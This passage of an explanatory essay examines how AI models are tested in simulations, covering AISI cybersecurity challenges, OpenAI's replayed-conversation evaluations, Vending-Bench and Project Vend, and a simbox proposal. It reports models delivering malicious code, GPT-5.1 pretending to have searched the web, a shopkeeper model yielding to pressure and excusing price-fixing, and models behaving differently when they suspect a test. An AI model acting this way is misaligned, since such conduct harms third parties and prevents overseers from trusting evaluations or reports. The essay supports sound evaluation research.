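Mythos 5 did the worst of the three models by a wide margin in both simulations, which is decent support for a claim about how the models rank. The results don't establish how harmful each model is, since a developer would judge Opus 5 nearly safe from one simulation and alarming from the other. The scenarios and the definitions of harm differ, and neither team can say which simulation is closer to what the model would do on a real network. Anthropic also reports that in its replication the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and it is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

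The newer Claude models were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of AISI's challenges. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from the models' better guessing about when they are being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that better training contributed, since adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. Both explanations could be true, and no published work has yet shown how much each contributes.

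Researchers can test the effect of suspicion by changing it and leaving the rest of the test alone, as peralice did by adding a line. They can also suppress the internal activity that accompanies suspicion. When Anthropic did this with earlier models, the models behaved somewhat worse. Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones is less reliable, because the scenarios that look most staged may also have the crudest temptations.

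Suspicion can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks its victims are fictional. GPT-6 Astra, made by OpenAI, tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of AISI's challenges and stated in 89 per cent that its results were fabricated. It might be more careful on a real network, but AISI advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway, since models also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million tasks would have 7,600 such cases.

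None of this explains why the tests before Mythos 5's release gave so little warning. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's conduct roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which delivered malicious code in only 8 per cent of AISI's challenges, though it often ran out of memory for the task first. Mythos 5 rarely voiced suspicion in those challenges, so awareness of being tested is probably not the main reason. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so, as with the school buses, the tests omitted the situation that mattered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 records that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned conduct from "very low" to "low" after the incidents.

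UK AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes protect outsiders but make the tests somewhat less realistic, and the July test was informative about conduct largely because it used the real internet.

### Tests built from real conversations

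If models can detect that a scenario is staged, developers can start from real conversations instead. OpenAI described this approach in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Its researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have a new model write a replacement. A second model then checks the new replies for misconduct. The conversations retain users' typing errors and half-explained requests, and the models' outputs expressed suspicion of a test about as rarely as in ordinary use.

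The replies exposed a habit of GPT-5.1 that no one had thought to test for. The model would use its web browser as a calculator and then behave as though it had searched for something, because a fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. OpenAI reported that this habit accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release, so the method had found the problem that mattered most in use. This is encouraging, but it concerns a common problem in a product that people were already using in much the same way.

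Rare faults are as hard to rule out here as they are for driverless cars. Even if 100,000 replayed conversations contained no case of some misconduct, a service with a billion conversations a week could still have about 30,000 cases a week. The replayed conversations were also held with an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for other things. Ordinary chats are unlikely to have included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution.

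As in other replays, the recorded person cannot react to anything new, so the test stops after one reply unless a language model plays the user from then on. Agents that use tools raise the same problem, because once the new model runs a different command from the old one, the recording no longer shows what the computer would have returned. The test then has to supply an invented result, which a resourceful model may recognize as fake. OpenAI has nevertheless extended simulated deployment to its own coding agents, and by September 2026 it was using the method on internal traffic to forecast misconduct.

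### A simulated shop and a real one

Even a model that behaves in good faith throughout may do much worse in reality than in its test. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees, ordered stock by email and set prices. A formula calculated sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

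The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and inventory, while one person who tried the same task finished with $844. Some individual runs were bizarre. In one, the model misunderstood a delivery, decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. In about a month the shop's assets fell from $1,000 to under $800.

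The simulated customers in Vending-Bench follow formulas and respond to a price only by buying more or less, but Claudius's real customers also messaged it, appealed to fairness and talked it into discount codes. They found, much as the warehouse workers did, that it gave in when pressed. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one customer asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, Claudius stocked metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also missed opportunities, such as an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

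The fall in assets cannot be compared directly with the simulated profit, because the models, tools and goods all differed. The customers were also unusual, since they were staff at an AI company who enjoyed finding an AI's weak points and knew they were taking part in an experiment. But the episode clearly refutes the idea that a model able to make money in Vending-Bench could run any small shop.

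In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better records of costs and stock and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to other cities, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to these procedures. It also added an AI manager, which cut the number of discounts but still approved far more requests for leniency than it refused.

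The shopkeeper was still easy to talk into bad decisions. It was willing to agree a future price for a bulk purchase of onions until someone pointed out that American law bans such contracts, and it offered a person a security job at less than the legal minimum wage. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* who got a similar machine soon persuaded it to give its goods away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. Good records had fixed the bookkeeping but did little to curb the model's tendency to please whoever was talking to it.

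Andon Labs made its next simulator, Vending-Bench 2, harsher by including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A simulated business can reveal misconduct as well as incompetence. Anthropic mentions one in which Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical. But the developers learned which tricks to simulate partly by watching people use them, and they would probably learn more from a shop in another place.

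### Whole designs in closed worlds

All these tests examine a model that already knows about computers, AI companies and experiments. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes testing AI agents that know about none of these. The agents would grow up inside a *simbox*, a closed simulated world with, say, medieval technology, and learn everything they know from living there. Developers would watch how the agents treated the other inhabitants, then change the agents' architecture and way of learning and raise another generation.

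The proposal aims to avoid suspicion by using an agent that has no concept of computers. Such an agent has little reason to think that its king or its neighbour is part of a software test, so the developers do not need to make each scene convincing to an expert. It would also be badly placed to attack the outside world because it would not know that world existed.

Developers could also use a simbox to test whether an agent still cares what happens to others after becoming far more powerful than them, which would be too dangerous to try anywhere else. If the agent became a tyrant, the developers would lose only some computing time. Testing a single finished model can't show whether its kindness is a reliable result of its design or a chance result of its upbringing, but developers could find out by repeating the experiment in hundreds of worlds, including ones they had held back while choosing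 the design.

The difficulty comes when developers use the design outside the simulation. A useful AI system has to know about computers, so they would have to train a new agent or teach the old one a great deal that it had never encountered. A new agent would have the same design as the tested one but different experience. Cannell's inference works if conduct depends mainly on the design. Anthropic's finding that extra training exercises reduced biased reasoning suggests that experience also matters a lot, at least in language models.

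Today's leading models are also poorly suited to the plan because they acquire most of their abilities from human writing, which is full of references to computers, simulations and stories about AI. Removing all of that would make a model much less useful, and a filtering mistake could let in the idea the developers wanted to keep out. Cannell had in mind agents that learn more like animals and children do, but nobody has yet trained one to near human ability.

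Choosing designs by how they behave in simboxes would also bring back the simulation optimisation bias. If the inhabitants of every simulated world were easy to get on with, the winning design might have been gentle only because it never met a serious rival.

A simbox would probably be more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them. If a design produced tyrants in most of its worlds, its developers would have a strong reason to drop it, even though some of those failures might be false alarms. A design that produced kind rulers in every world would still need further tests, because its first agent to learn that simulations exist would be in a situation that none of its predecessors had faced.
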